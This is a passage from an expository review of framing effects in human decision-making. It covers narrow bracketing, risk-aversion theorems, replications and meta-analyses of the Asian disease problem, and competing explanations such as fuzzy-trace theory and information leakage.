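Incentives make people pay attention and think for longer, so they should help with careless errors more than with errors of perception or intuition. Tversky and Kahneman compare the marble lotteries to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the arrowheads on two lines make the shorter one look longer. Paying people to look harder does not remove the illusion, but drawing a rectangle around the lines lets them work out which is longer.

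The weak point of the thesis is that Tversky and Kahneman have no measure of how "transparent" a problem is apart from whether people choose correctly, which makes it hard to predict how people will respond to a new problem. They accept that an expert might see at once which merged lottery is better.

### Narrow bracketing

Economists use "narrow bracketing" to mean making each of several decisions as if it were the only one, and "broad bracketing" to mean choosing among the combined results. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) repeated the concurrent decisions at University College London. The small-stakes version had a sure gain of £2.40, a sure loss of £7.50 and gambles with £10 at stake. Participants learned a day in advance that they would receive £22 for coming, so that if they lost any of it, they would feel as if they were losing their own money.

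| How participants saw the options | Stakes | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Two decisions | Small, real | 28% of 53 |
| Two decisions | Small, hypothetical | 34% of 44 |
| Two decisions | 100 times larger, hypothetical | 54% of 48 |
| Four combined gambles | Small, real | 0% of 45 |

In a survey that used large hypothetical stakes and a representative sample of Americans, 66% chose A and D when they faced two decisions, and 6% chose that pair when the gambles were combined. The effect therefore replicates, but with real money it was less than half the 60% that Tversky and Kahneman found.

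The lower figure does not mean that fewer people bracketed narrowly, because someone who likes both gambles can judge each decision alone without choosing A and D. About half of the participants with small real stakes preferred the gamble B to the sure gain. To separate taste for risk from bracketing, Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted the survey answers with a model in which some people bracket broadly and the rest narrowly, and estimated that 89% bracket narrowly. The model assumes that everyone values money in the same way, which is surely false. But they calculate that even with any mixture of tastes, broad bracketers who prefer more money to less could account for at most 33% of the choices in two comparable survey groups.

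One of Rabin and Weizsäcker's results counts against the transparency thesis. In another pair of survey decisions, the worse combination was an even chance of losing $1,000 or losing nothing, and the better one was an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. The second clearly dominates the first, yet 29% of those who saw the combined gambles chose the first. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation.

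Someone who chooses A and D has failed to combine the decisions, but may not have considered each one in isolation, which is called narrow bracketing. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, tested for narrow bracketing directly by giving students the same decision both alone and alongside others. A narrow bracketer should choose the same thing each time. The students divided money between assets, divided money between strangers, and shopped for imaginary fruit.

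In the shopping task, the payment in dollars was 2/5 · (√apples + √oranges)², and students had a printed table so they didn't have to calculate it. One round had two budgets: 8 tokens, with apples at 2 tokens each and oranges at 1, and 24 tokens, with both fruits at 2. Someone who optimizes each budget separately buys 1 apple and 6 oranges with the first and 6 of each with the second, for a total of 7 apples and 12 oranges, worth $14.93. Spending the first budget entirely on oranges, which cost half as much there, would allow 7 apples and 13 oranges for the same tokens. The best total is 10 of each, worth $16.

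Across the three experiments, Ellis and Freeman found that 40–43% of students chose consistently with narrow bracketing, 0–16% chose consistently with broad bracketing, and the rest fitted neither. They also assigned each student to the model that fitted best, adjusting for how easily each model fits any data. By this measure, 74% were narrow bracketers, 13% were broad and 6% were in between. Many of the 74% therefore bracketed narrowly only approximately.

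Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, tested whether people bracket narrowly even when avoiding it takes hardly any effort. They paid online workers to decode sequences of letters. One group chose between totals, such as 15 sequences for $6 or 30 sequences for more. Another group had to do 15 sequences for $2 anyway, and chose between no extra sequences for an extra $4 and 15 extra sequences for more. The totals were the same for both groups, and the second group could find them with two small additions. In one scenario, workers who saw totals wanted at least $2.88 on average for the additional 15 sequences, while those who saw extras wanted $2.07. A third group with no compulsory sequences wanted $2.31, so already having 15 sequences to do did not make workers ask for more. Across scenarios, the wording changed the average by 13–28%.

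### Who can safely decide one thing at a time

One of Tversky and Kahneman's safeguards, a canonical representation, could have prevented these mistakes. For the concurrent decisions, this would mean adding the outcomes together before valuing them. For the marbles, it could be a cumulative table that shows the chance of doing at least as well as each amount. The better lottery has a 7% chance of winning at least $45, compared with 6% for the other, and a 98% chance of losing no more than $10, compared with 97%. The two lotteries are equal at every other amount.

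Putting lotteries in a standard form makes choices consistent, but not necessarily good. Merging equal payoffs also standardises a lottery, and Tversky and Kahneman think people often do this themselves to simplify a problem. Someone who always merged colours with equal payoffs would choose the same marble lottery from both descriptions, but it might be the worse one.

Their other safeguard, valuing money and probability in strict proportion, doesn't require people to combine the options, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. On average, A is worth $240 and B is worth $250, while C and D are both worth −$750, so someone who follows this rule takes B and never ends up with A and D. The same person would also take an 80% chance of $45, worth $36, over a sure $30, but only 22% of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents did. Most people dislike this kind of risk too much to follow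 the rule, and they don't combine options readily enough for a standard form to protect them.

Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that someone who dislikes risk can decide one thing at a time without loss only in a special case. Their theorem uses the risk premium of a gamble, which is its average payoff minus the sure sum that the person values equally. If adding a fixed amount to every outcome of some gamble changes a person's risk premium by more than δ, then there is a pair of independent choices in which bracketing narrowly leaves that person with a combination that is worse by δ.

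The concurrent decisions show why, because B is D with $1,000 added to each outcome. Someone might value B at $230, a premium of $20, and D at −$740, a premium of −$10. They would take a sure $231 over B but choose D over a sure loss of $741, leaving them with D plus $231. The opposite choices would have given them B minus $741, which has the same outcomes and probabilities as D plus $259. They have given up $28, and offers closer to their valuations could raise this to almost $30, the difference between the premiums.

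Nothing in this argument requires people to seek risk among losses. Someone who is cautious everywhere, but less so when richer, can fall into the same trap. Among people who maximise expected utility, the only ones who are safe have constant absolute risk aversion, or utility of the form

u(x) = −e^(−rx)

with straight-line utility as the limiting case when r approaches zero. Adding k to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by e^(−rk), so the ranking stays the same. This would also protect someone in the $300 and $500 problems, where moving the reference point adds the same amount to every outcome. But it requires people to treat a given gamble identically however rich they are, and Rabin and Weizsäcker note that economists widely agree this is not the best description of behaviour. From their survey, they estimate that a typical person could be led to give up about $183 in a single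 pair of choices. They do not claim to know how often such pairs occur in ordinary life.

*Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) extends the result beyond expected utility. It considers a firm whose employees choose separately among independent gambles. Their combined choices are sure to avoid stochastic dominance only if all employees value gambles by the same rule. That rule must be a weighted average of the sure sums that people with different constant degrees of risk aversion would accept in place of a gamble. Unlike a single value of r, such a rule can favour some risks and avoid others.

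People who value related gambles separately can choose a combination that leaves them worse off for certain. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, study people who sort their sources of income into brackets, value each bracket at the sure sum they consider equally good, and add these sums. If the sources can be correlated, such a person always obeys dominance only when they choose as if everything were in one bracket. For example, suppose one bet pays $100 if a coin lands heads and another pays $100 if the same coin lands tails. Together they pay $100 for certain. Someone who values each bet separately at $45 would choose two sure payments of $46 instead, and would finish with $92.

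## Replications, meta-analyses and field studies

Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem produced a framing gap of 50 percentage points. Researchers who repeat it usually find a gap of 20 to 30 points in the same direction. Hardly anyone doubts that the effect exists, but how far it extends beyond this one problem is still an open question.

### Estimates on a common scale

Reviews usually report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. If shoppers' ratings of beef have a standard deviation of 2 points and one label raises the average by 1 point, d is 0.5. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Choices between two options have no rating scale, but a standard formula turns d into a correlation r between frame and choice:

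r = d / √(d² + 4)

When the percentages choosing an option under the two frames are equally far above and below 50%, r equals the framing gap. Kühberger gives the example of d = 0.60, which corresponds to 64% choosing an option under one frame and 36% under the other.

In 1998, Kühberger published a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average of the results of earlier studies. Kühberger and Steiger extended it in 2018. Kühberger, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Perner (1999), in *The Effects of Framing, Reflection, Probability, and Payoff on Risk Preference*, averaged only the results of experiments that resembled the disease problem. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave the disease problem to 36 groups of people. Im and Chen (2022) analysed answers from an international survey. DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Psychological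 Science With Metastudies*, varied the problem in many ways at once.

| Source | Evidence | Effect size | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis | Over 200 results, about 30,000 people | d = 0.31 | about 15 points |
| Kühberger and colleagues, 1999 | Over 40 studies like the disease problem | | 22 points (63% and 41%) |
| Steiger and Kühberger, 2018 | Meta-analysis corrected for unpublished studies | d = 0.52 | about 25 points |
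| Klein and colleagues | 36 samples, 6,271 people | d = 0.60 | about 29 points |
| Im and Chen | 49 countries, over 100,000 people | h = 0.61 | about 30 points |
| DeKay and colleagues | Many versions of the problem | | about 26 points |

The measure h compares two percentages and is similar in size to d. The gaps calculated from d and h assume that choices are centered on 50%. The lowest figure, from 1998, averages over a wide range of tasks. The results for the disease problem and its close variants all fall between 22 and 30 points.

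### Repeating one problem in many places

In Klein and colleagues' Many Labs project, each participating team gave the same short computer session to at least about 80 people, some in laboratories and some online. Its version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem named the participants' own country and left out the word "Asian", but was otherwise close to the original. The framing effect was d = 0.60, about half of the 1.13 that Klein and colleagues give for the original experiment.

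The gap was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, and no sample showed a significant gap in the opposite direction. The other 14% are not evidence that the effect is absent in some places, because an experiment with 80 people would miss a true gap of 29 points about a quarter of the time. The results varied between samples no more than chance would produce, and they did not differ detectably between online and laboratory participants, or between the United States and elsewhere.

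This kind of project gives an unusually trustworthy average, because every team's result counts whether or not it is significant. It is worse at detecting small differences between countries, and most of the samples came from rich Western ones. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed a much larger survey of 88,181 people in 47 countries. The effect was present overall (d = 0.69), but its size varied between countries by more than chance would predict. National income did not clearly explain the variation.

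Im and Chen used data from the same survey, so the two analyses are not independent confirmations. The researchers recruited people through social media, and nearly three quarters were women, so the national samples are a poor basis for ranking countries.

Rachev and colleagues argue that the effect was larger than in Many Labs because people were under stress. Part of the increase may come from a difference in calculation, because Rachev and colleagues derived d from log odds, whereas the Many Labs figure of 0.60 matches a calculation from Klein and colleagues' chi-square statistic. Converting that statistic to log odds first would give about 0.65, which leaves little of the increase to explain. Within the survey, people who reported more stress or more worry about the virus showed slightly larger framing effects.

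### Results that nobody published

A meta-analysis can cover far more tasks than a replication, but it mostly relies on published results. If journals prefer significant findings, small studies will be published mainly when they happen to find large effects, and the estimated average effect will be too high. Researchers look for this bias by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely but evenly around the average, so a shortage of small studies with weak effects suggests that some are missing.

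Steiger and Kühberger's correction for missing studies gave d = 0.52, higher than the 1998 average. Kühberger takes this to mean that publication bias has not inflated the effect. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. They combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, in which people judged a moral matter described in positive or negative terms. The average for between-person designs was d = 0.50, but few small studies had weak effects, and many results were suspiciously close to the threshold of statistical significance. Adding hypothetical missing studies until the funnel plot was symmetrical took 93 studies and reduced the estimate to d = 0.22, equivalent to a gap of only about 11 points between the two framings.

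These two meta-analyses cover largely the same subject. Of the 243 effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues collected, 116 came from the original disease problem, 91 from modified versions (for example, with a different catastrophe or number of lives), and only 36 from anything else. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether people's views on matters such as lying or stealing depend on wording.

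Many Labs settles much of the disagreement about the disease problem. In McDonald and colleagues' data, published studies of the original problem average d = 0.55, slightly below the 0.60 that Klein and colleagues found in Many Labs without selecting results. If publication bias had greatly inflated the published average, it should be well above 0.60. The correction to 0.22 also relies on the assumption that small studies show larger effects because those with weaker effects went unpublished, but the small studies might instead have used problems that produce stronger effects. No comparable project exists for less familiar moral questions, where the lower estimate could be closer to the truth.

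The size of the framing effect matters to a dispute in moral philosophy. Intuitionists hold that some moral judgements are justified without any supporting argument. McDonald and colleagues reply that judgements that change with irrelevant changes in wording are too unreliable to be justified this way, at least when mistakes have serious consequences. They accept that no experiment can determine how much unreliability is too much.

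### Many versions instead of one

In Many Labs, Klein and colleagues showed that different people respond similarly to one particular text, but they could not show that this holds across different texts. In response, Monin and Oppenheimer's *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling* urged researchers to include several versions of their material in each experiment. Otherwise, a result may depend on something peculiar to one story, such as the one about 600 people and a disease.

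Meta-analyses provide some of this variety. Steiger and Kühberger found that d ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 across types of task, which corresponds to gaps of about 8 to 41 points. But it is hard to tell from a meta-analysis why one type has a larger effect. If the studies about money also used more students, or showed each person several problems, any of these differences could be responsible.

A metastudy avoids this difficulty by splitting one large experiment into many tiny ones. The researchers list the features of a problem that might matter, then randomly draw combinations of them and give each combination to a few people. DeKay and colleagues wrote problems about human lives, animals, money and crops. They multiplied or divided the amounts at stake by up to ten and used 13 probabilities, written as fractions, percentages or words. These features alone allow more than 600 combinations.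 They also varied the order and layout of the options, gave some pairs of options unequal average outcomes, and sometimes replaced the sure option with one that was only slightly risky.

Researchers can learn almost nothing about one version from a few answers to it. But they can compare all the problems about money with all those about lives. Because they combined the features at random, the other features should be similar in both sets, so a difference in the framing gap must come from the subject matter or from chance.

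Using many versions also makes the overall average more precise. If the true gap varies across versions with a standard deviation of 10 points, this variation alone would give the average from four versions a standard error of about 5 points, however many people took part. With 400 versions, it would contribute only half a point.

The average gap in the metastudy was about 26 points, and it held up well across almost all the features, which is good evidence that the effect does not depend on the details of the disease story. However, a metastudy can only test features that its designers thought to vary. In later experiments, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) found that the gap depends partly on which outcomes each option mentions. A follow-up study, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched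 and Complete*, still found an effect with full descriptions.

### A difference between frames or a majority in each

Researchers can count a result as a framing effect if choices differ significantly between the gain and loss groups, or only if most people play safe with gains and gamble with losses. A result can meet the first criterion but not the second. Kühberger imagines an experiment with 30 people in each group, in which 10 choose the sure gain and 3 choose the sure loss. The gap of 23 percentage points is statistically significant, but two thirds of the gain group gambled.

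Description invariance requires only that a group choose the sure option equally often under both wordings, whether that share is 50% or 90%. Expected utility theory doesn't require an even split either, because it allows people to be risk-averse or risk-seeking. Comparing the share in each frame with 50% tests whether people's attitude to risk reverses between frames, as prospect theory predicts for typical choosers.

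Kühberger adds that a test against 50% is unfair if researchers count any departure from it as support for prospect theory. They could just as well test whether everyone chooses the sure gain and the risky loss, and prospect theory would fail that test. Neither theory models how often people make errors. Huizenga and colleagues (2023) turned four explanations of framing into exact formulas and tested them against each other. Most people's choices were best fitted by a mixture of ideas from different explanations.

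The experiments that Kühberger and colleagues reviewed in 1999 pass both tests on average, with 63% choosing the sure gain and 41% the sure loss. But they count against one prediction of the 1992 version of prospect theory. Because people give small probabilities too much weight, that version predicts that they will gamble when the gain is unlikely and take the sure option when the loss is unlikely. The usual framing effect should therefore reverse at low probabilities, but the meta-analysis found no such reversal.

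### Attribute and goal framing

There is less evidence on wordings that do not involve a gamble. For attribute framing, such as labelling beef by its lean or its fat, *A meta-analytic review of framming effect* (Piñon and Gambara) found an average d of 0.26 in studies from 1997 to 2003. Kühberger cites a later meta-analysis of 25 studies about food, with an overall effect of 0.47. In those studies, the positive wording considerably improved people's attitudes to the food (d = 0.82) but hardly affected what they intended to do (d = 0.05).

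Reviews of goal framing conflict. Piñon and Gambara reported d = 0.44, as large as their figure for risky choice. O'Keefe and Jensen's later reviews of persuasive messages found about 0.10, and other recent meta-analyses have also found very small, mostly non-significant effects. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. In a review of messages about sustainable consumption, positive wording was more effective in 12 studies and negative wording in 10. A review of 24 randomised trials about cancer found that messages about losses slightly improved detection behaviour in the short run, but that the wording made no difference to attitudes or intentions.

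The more recent reviews are more convincing, because they agree across several topics and Piñon and Gambara covered only seven years of research. But they don't show that people are better at recognising equivalent descriptions when they read health leaflets. A leaflet that persuades almost nobody under either wording cannot produce a large gap between the two, whereas a forced choice between two programmes for fighting a disease can.

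### Which people change their answers

In a review of moral framing, Demaree-Cotton concluded from gaps of around 20 percentage points between frames that about 80% of people's moral intuitions do not depend on the frame. McDonald and colleagues object that this does not follow, because the gap shows only the minimum share of people whose answers would change with the frame, as in the disease problem.

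Within-person designs can settle this, but only 19 of the 109 articles in McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis used them. Their average effect was d = 0.67, compared with 0.50 for between-person designs. The larger number doesn't mean that people are more susceptible when they see both frames, because the two versions of d divide by different things. The within-person version divides the average change by the standard deviation of people's changes. If ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers, the same average shift gives

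d(within) = d(between) / √(2(1 − ρ))

When people's responses to the two wordings correlate at 0.72, a between-person d of 0.50 becomes a within-person d of 0.67, even though the wording shifts responses by the same amount.

Kühberger finds no consistent relationship between framing effects and how much people enjoy thinking, how much they trust their intuition or how open-minded they are. Skill with numbers also makes little difference. How people make a particular decision seems to matter more than their traits, since hurrying them tends to increase the effect and making them deliberate tends to reduce it.

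Whether participants see one frame or both may explain some of the inconsistency. Keith Stanovich and Richard West (1998) gave students both versions of the disease problem and found that those who contradicted themselves scored somewhat lower on tests of cognitive ability. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, found that people who enjoy thinking were just as susceptible to framing as others when they saw one frame, but were more consistent when they saw both. Thoughtful people apparently notice when a problem is repeated and take care to answer it the same way, but they do not spontaneously reword the first version they see.

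People who recognise the disease problem still show most of the framing effect. In Rachev and colleagues' survey, the effect among the nearly 7,000 people who said they recognised the problem was roughly a fifth smaller, in log odds, than among those who did not. Other differences between people are also modest. McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference between students and non-students. A meta-analysis of 18 studies found that younger adults took somewhat more risks than older ones under gain wording, but not under loss wording.

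### Real stakes and everyday behaviour

No lives depend on how people answer the disease problem. Experimenters can create real consequences by using money instead, usually in a version of the $300 and $500 problems with actual payments.

Kühberger and colleagues (2002) compared real and hypothetical payments of different sizes. They found the usual framing effect with larger payments, but with small ones people tended to gamble under both wordings. Paying for real did not eliminate the effect. The small payments may also explain why Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants, who played for a few pounds, were so willing to gamble.

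Starlings show a similar effect when they choose between amounts of real food. Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) trained some birds to expect one pellet and others to expect seven, then offered both groups a choice between a guaranteed four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Like people, the birds took more risks when the options fell short of what they expected. This does not violate description invariance, because training changes a bird's actual experience, but it suggests that reference points influence choice even without language.

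Few studies outside the laboratory compare wordings that are clearly equivalent. In *Are Experimental Economists Prone to Framing Effects?*, Simon Gächter and colleagues (2009) did so with registration fees for an economics conference. Some people read about a discount for registering early and others about a penalty for registering late, but the fees and the deadline were the same. Among PhD students, 93% registered early when they read about the penalty, compared with 67% when they read about the discount. More senior economists were not noticeably affected, perhaps because of their expertise or because they were less worried about the money. One conference cannot support a general claim about experts, especially since the lung cancer problem affected physicians as much as patients.

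Most of the evidence on health behaviour shows no framing effect. In Rachev and colleagues' survey, neither the frame people read in the disease problem nor the answer they gave was related to whether they said they had done everything they could to limit the spread of the coronavirus. This is a weak test, because one sentence about an imaginary disease was unlikely to change how people reported their own behaviour. But Rachev and colleagues also cite experiments that framed the health messages directly. Telling people that a lockdown would save 100,000 lives, or that 100,000 people would die without one, made no difference to how long they thought restrictions should last. Warning people about what they could lose by ignoring safety advice made them more anxious, but no more willing to follow it.

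According to PoliSciData's summary of the meta-analysis *Real, but Limited*, political framing has medium-sized effects on citizens' attitudes and emotions but a negligible effect on their behaviour. These results are only indirect evidence about description invariance, because political frames often emphasise different facts.

In everyday life, people also learn about their options from sources other than the description. Poor and Isaac (2023) found that attribute framing effects shrink or disappear when people consume the product and attend to how it makes them feel. For example, someone who has eaten ground beef can judge it by that experience instead of by the percentage of lean or fat on the label.

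## Whether the two wordings really say the same thing

A framing effect violates description invariance only if the two descriptions are equivalent. In the disease problem, the numbers match, but the sure option is described less completely than the gamble. The gain wording of the sure option mentions only the 200 people who live, and the loss wording mentions only the 400 who die, while the gamble accounts for all 600 in both wordings. If readers draw different conclusions about the people left out, they are answering a different question under each wording, and their answers need not conflict.

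### The people the sure option leaves out

Kühberger tested this in 1995 by completing the sure option, so that participants read, for example, "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports that this eliminated the framing effect. Druckman got the same result in 2001 with "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". Kühberger points out that Druckman's sentence changes two things at once, since it gives both numbers and uses both "saved" and "die".

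Kühberger proposes that a sure option sounds good if it mentions only survivors and bad if it mentions only deaths. If it mentions both, it sounds mixed, as the gamble always does, and people no longer have an emotional reason to choose or avoid it. Kühberger and Gradl (2013) found support for this when they asked people to rate each option separately. The wording changed ratings of the sure option but had little effect on ratings of the gamble.

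In the 1995 experiments, Kühberger reversed the effect by describing the sure option only with a negation. People were more willing to choose it when they read "200 people will not die" in a problem about deaths than when they read "400 people will not be saved" in a problem about saving lives. Prospect theory does not readily explain this, because it has no rule for whether 400 people not being saved is a loss or the absence of a gain.

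### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

In 2014, the psychologist David Mandel proposed that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". On this reading, the sure option saves between 200 and 600 people under gain wording, but between 0 and 200 under loss wording. If every number in each range were equally likely, it would save 400 people on average in the first case and 100 in the second, while the gamble would save 200 on average in both. Someone who only wanted to save as many people as possible would then take the sure option under gain wording and gamble under loss wording.

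Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly" to the numbers. *Exactly* (Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, 2013) reports that the framing gap fell from 32 points to 16 in the experiment closest to the original. But Mandel had only about 38 people per group, so the 16-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish it from zero or from 32. Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who uses "exactly" when he runs the problem in class each year, found a gap of 38 points among 250 students.

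Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, gave 52 German-speaking students both wordings with the German word for "exactly", separated by unrelated language tasks. They also found an effect:

| Wording of the numbers | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, original | 58% | 26% | 32 |
| Mandel, "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 |
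| Simonsohn's classes, "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| Claus and Walch, "exactly" | 52% | 35% | 17 |

Mandel also asked people what they had taken the numbers to mean. The framing effect appeared only among the 64% who said "at least". However, Mandel asked straight after the choice, and Claus and Walch suspect that some people picked the interpretation that justified what they had just chosen. When Claus put other tasks between the choice and the question about meaning in 2022, 79% said they had read the numbers as exact, and the framing effect appeared among these people as well as the rest.

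Mandel found a larger effect when the text said "at least". This confirms that reading the numbers as minimums would matter, but it also suggests that many people don't read them that way, because adding the words would change nothing for those who already did. Tversky and Kahneman's gap was smaller in the version that called the consequences exact, as Mandel's theory predicts, but it was still 50 points.

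The theory is least plausible for money. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that anyone reads a sure gain or loss in a gambling problem as a minimum. The sure option in Tversky and Kahneman's $300 and $500 problems is also fully described, because a person who gains $100 on top of $300 knows the full result. Neither incomplete descriptions nor the "at least" reading can easily explain the 36-point gap between those problems.

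Claus and Walch compared the German equivalents of "up to" and "at most", which both set a maximum. If people were responding to the possible range of survivors, both expressions should reverse the usual effect, because "400" would be the most who could die and "200" the most who could live. Only "at most" reversed it. Among 101 students, 42% chose the sure option when at most 200 people would be saved and 56% when at most 400 would die. With "up to", the figures were 59% and 45%, the usual direction. The difference between the two expressions was only just statistically significant, but they found a similar one when they described a research team's successes and failures.

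They suggest that "up to" and "at most" direct attention to different people. It sounds natural to say "it is good that up to 200 people will be saved", but odd to say "it is good that at most 200 people will be saved", because "at most" brings to mind those who will not be saved. The linguist Bart Geurts used the same kind of sentence to argue that the original wordings differ in meaning, since someone who is glad about 200 rescues would hardly say they are glad about 400 deaths. McKenzie and colleagues accept the observation but question why it should matter to a rational chooser if both sentences give the same information.

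### Some saved, or none

Fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd applied to framing in 1991, explains the effect without assuming that anyone misreads the numbers. It proposes that people tend to decide using the gist of a description, meaning the simplest version that still separates the options. In the disease problem, the gists are:

- under gain wording, "some people will be saved" against "some people will be saved or no one will be saved"
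- under loss wording, "some people will die" against "some people will die or no one will die"

In each pair, both options include "some", so the choice depends on comparing some with none. Saving some people is better than saving none, which favours the sure option, but some people dying is worse than none dying, which favours the gamble.

If Mandel were right, people's answers would be consistent with how they understood the options. Under fuzzy-trace theory, the answers would be inconsistent, because a person who knows that exactly 200 of 600 people will live can still answer the same problem differently depending on whether they think "some saved" or "some die".

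Researchers have tested fuzzy-trace theory against prospect theory by deleting parts of the gamble, and *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) repeated tests of this kind. Suppose the text gives only the one-third probability that 600 people will be saved and omits the two-thirds probability that no one will. In prospect theory, the missing part is worth π(2/3) · v(0), which is zero, so deleting it should make no difference. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the framing effect will vanish, because both options now mean "some saved". If the text instead keeps only the chance that no one will be saved, the comparison is between some and none, and fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the effect will grow. Experiments have usually found both results.

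These results count against prospect theory but do not single out fuzzy-trace theory. Kühberger's explanation predicts them too, because deleting the chance that no one is saved also leaves both options sounding good. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) therefore tried to remove the ambiguity about the missing people. They added "exactly" to the sure option and trained participants to fill in any outcomes that a description omitted. They still found framing effects, so this ambiguity cannot be the whole cause.

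### Eighty-one comparisons

The deletion experiments each tested a few versions of the problem. DeKay and Dou's *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* covers every version that can be made by mentioning each option's good side, its bad side or both. With two options, there are nine versions under gain wording and nine under loss wording. Comparing each gain version with each loss version gives 81 possible framing effects. A comparison is matched if both wordings mention the same sides of each option. The original disease problem is mismatched because the description of the sure option mentions only its good side under gain wording and only its bad side under loss wording.

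DeKay and Dou scored a description +1 if it mentions only the good side, −1 if it mentions only the bad side and 0 if it mentions both. They predicted the appeal of the gamble by subtracting the sure option's score from the gamble's. For the original problem, this gives 0 − 1 = −1 under gain wording and 0 − (−1) = +1 under loss wording, so people should gamble more under loss wording. When both options are described completely, every score is 0, so the wording should have no effect.

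The scores predicted choices well, but people still gambled more under loss wording than predicted. The effect appeared even when both options were fully described. But only 97 people made that comparison, and the sure option always came first, an order that sometimes enlarges the effect.

DeKay therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*. The sample resembled the adult population in gender, race, region and income, but was better educated. Each person made four choices, about 3,000 people at risk from a disease, 24,000 acres of crops, an investment of $15,000 and 7,200 animals threatened by a wildfire. They saw the same type of description each time, and the order of the options was random. The percentages below combine all four topics:

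| Descriptions | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: sure option half described, gamble complete | 76.2% | 52.5% | 23.7 |
| Both options complete | 75.0% | 65.1% | 9.9 |
| Sure option described only by a negation | 64.8% | 74.5% | −9.7 |
| Gamble without "none saved" or "none die" | 63.3% | 70.4% | −7.1 |
| Gamble with only "none saved" or "none die" | 88.7% | 17.7% | 71.0 |

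Choosing which outcomes to mention can thus triple the standard gap or reverse it, a far larger effect than changing "saved" to "die" alone could produce. This suggests that people do not spontaneously fill in what a description leaves out.

Completing both descriptions removed about 14 of the 24 points in the standard gap. Among the 477 people who chose between complete descriptions, loss wording multiplied the odds of gambling by 1.84 (95% confidence interval about 1.3 to 2.5). Across the nine matched comparisons, the gap ranged from 2 to 20 points and was statistically significant in seven.

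Kühberger and others may have found no effect because their samples were small. DeKay notes that most earlier studies with complete descriptions had fewer than 100 participants for that comparison. An experiment with 50 people in each group and one choice per person would detect a true gap of 10 points only about one time in five, so the earlier results are weak evidence that the gap is zero. Differences in country, topic and procedure could also have contributed to the null results.

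None of the existing versions of fuzzy-trace theory that DeKay tested predicts a framing effect with complete descriptions, because each option then has both a good and a bad gist, and the comparisons cancel out. DeKay proposes that a negation is less extreme than a zero. "400 people will not be saved" is bad, but less bad than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" is good, but less good than "no people will die".

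Suppose, following DeKay's estimates, that these negations score −0.23 and +0.23 instead of −1 and +1. The complete sure option then scores the average of its two halves:

- under gain wording, (1 − 0.23)/2 ≈ 0.39
- under loss wording, (0.23 − 1)/2 ≈ −0.39

The gamble still scores 0 under both wordings, so the sure option is slightly better under gain wording and slightly worse under loss wording. The predicted effect is 39% as large as the standard one, and the measured gap was 42% as large (9.9 points versus 23.7). Some of this agreement is expected, because DeKay estimated the scores from the same data and had not specified this version of the theory in advance. But the same estimates also accounted for the leftover effect in DeKay and Dou's earlier samples.

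This would explain why people respond to the wording, but it would not make their responses consistent. The complete descriptions specify how many live and how many die in every case. Unless "saved" and "die" convey something beyond those numbers, a 10-point gap means that at least a tenth of these choices would have changed under the other wording.

### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

A speaker's choice of words can convey more than their literal content. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, call this information leakage. They argue that logical equivalence, which means that if either description is true the other must be too, is too weak a test. Two descriptions are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

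They demonstrate the point with Bayes' rule. Let C be some background fact, and suppose that a speaker is more likely to use description A when C is true than when it is false. Hearing A should then make a listener more confident of C:

P(C | "A") / P(not C | "A") = P("A" | C) / P("A" | not C) × P(C) / P(not C)

The first fraction on the right is greater than 1, so the odds of C go up. If the only alternative is description B, hearing B makes C less likely.

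One of Sher and McKenzie's experiments provides numbers for this formula. Participants rolled a black-and-white die with five sides of one colour and one of the other, then described the results of six rolls. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice so that the rarer colour sometimes came up often. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% of participants reported the number of blacks if the die had one black side, but only 36% did if it had five. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than they expected.

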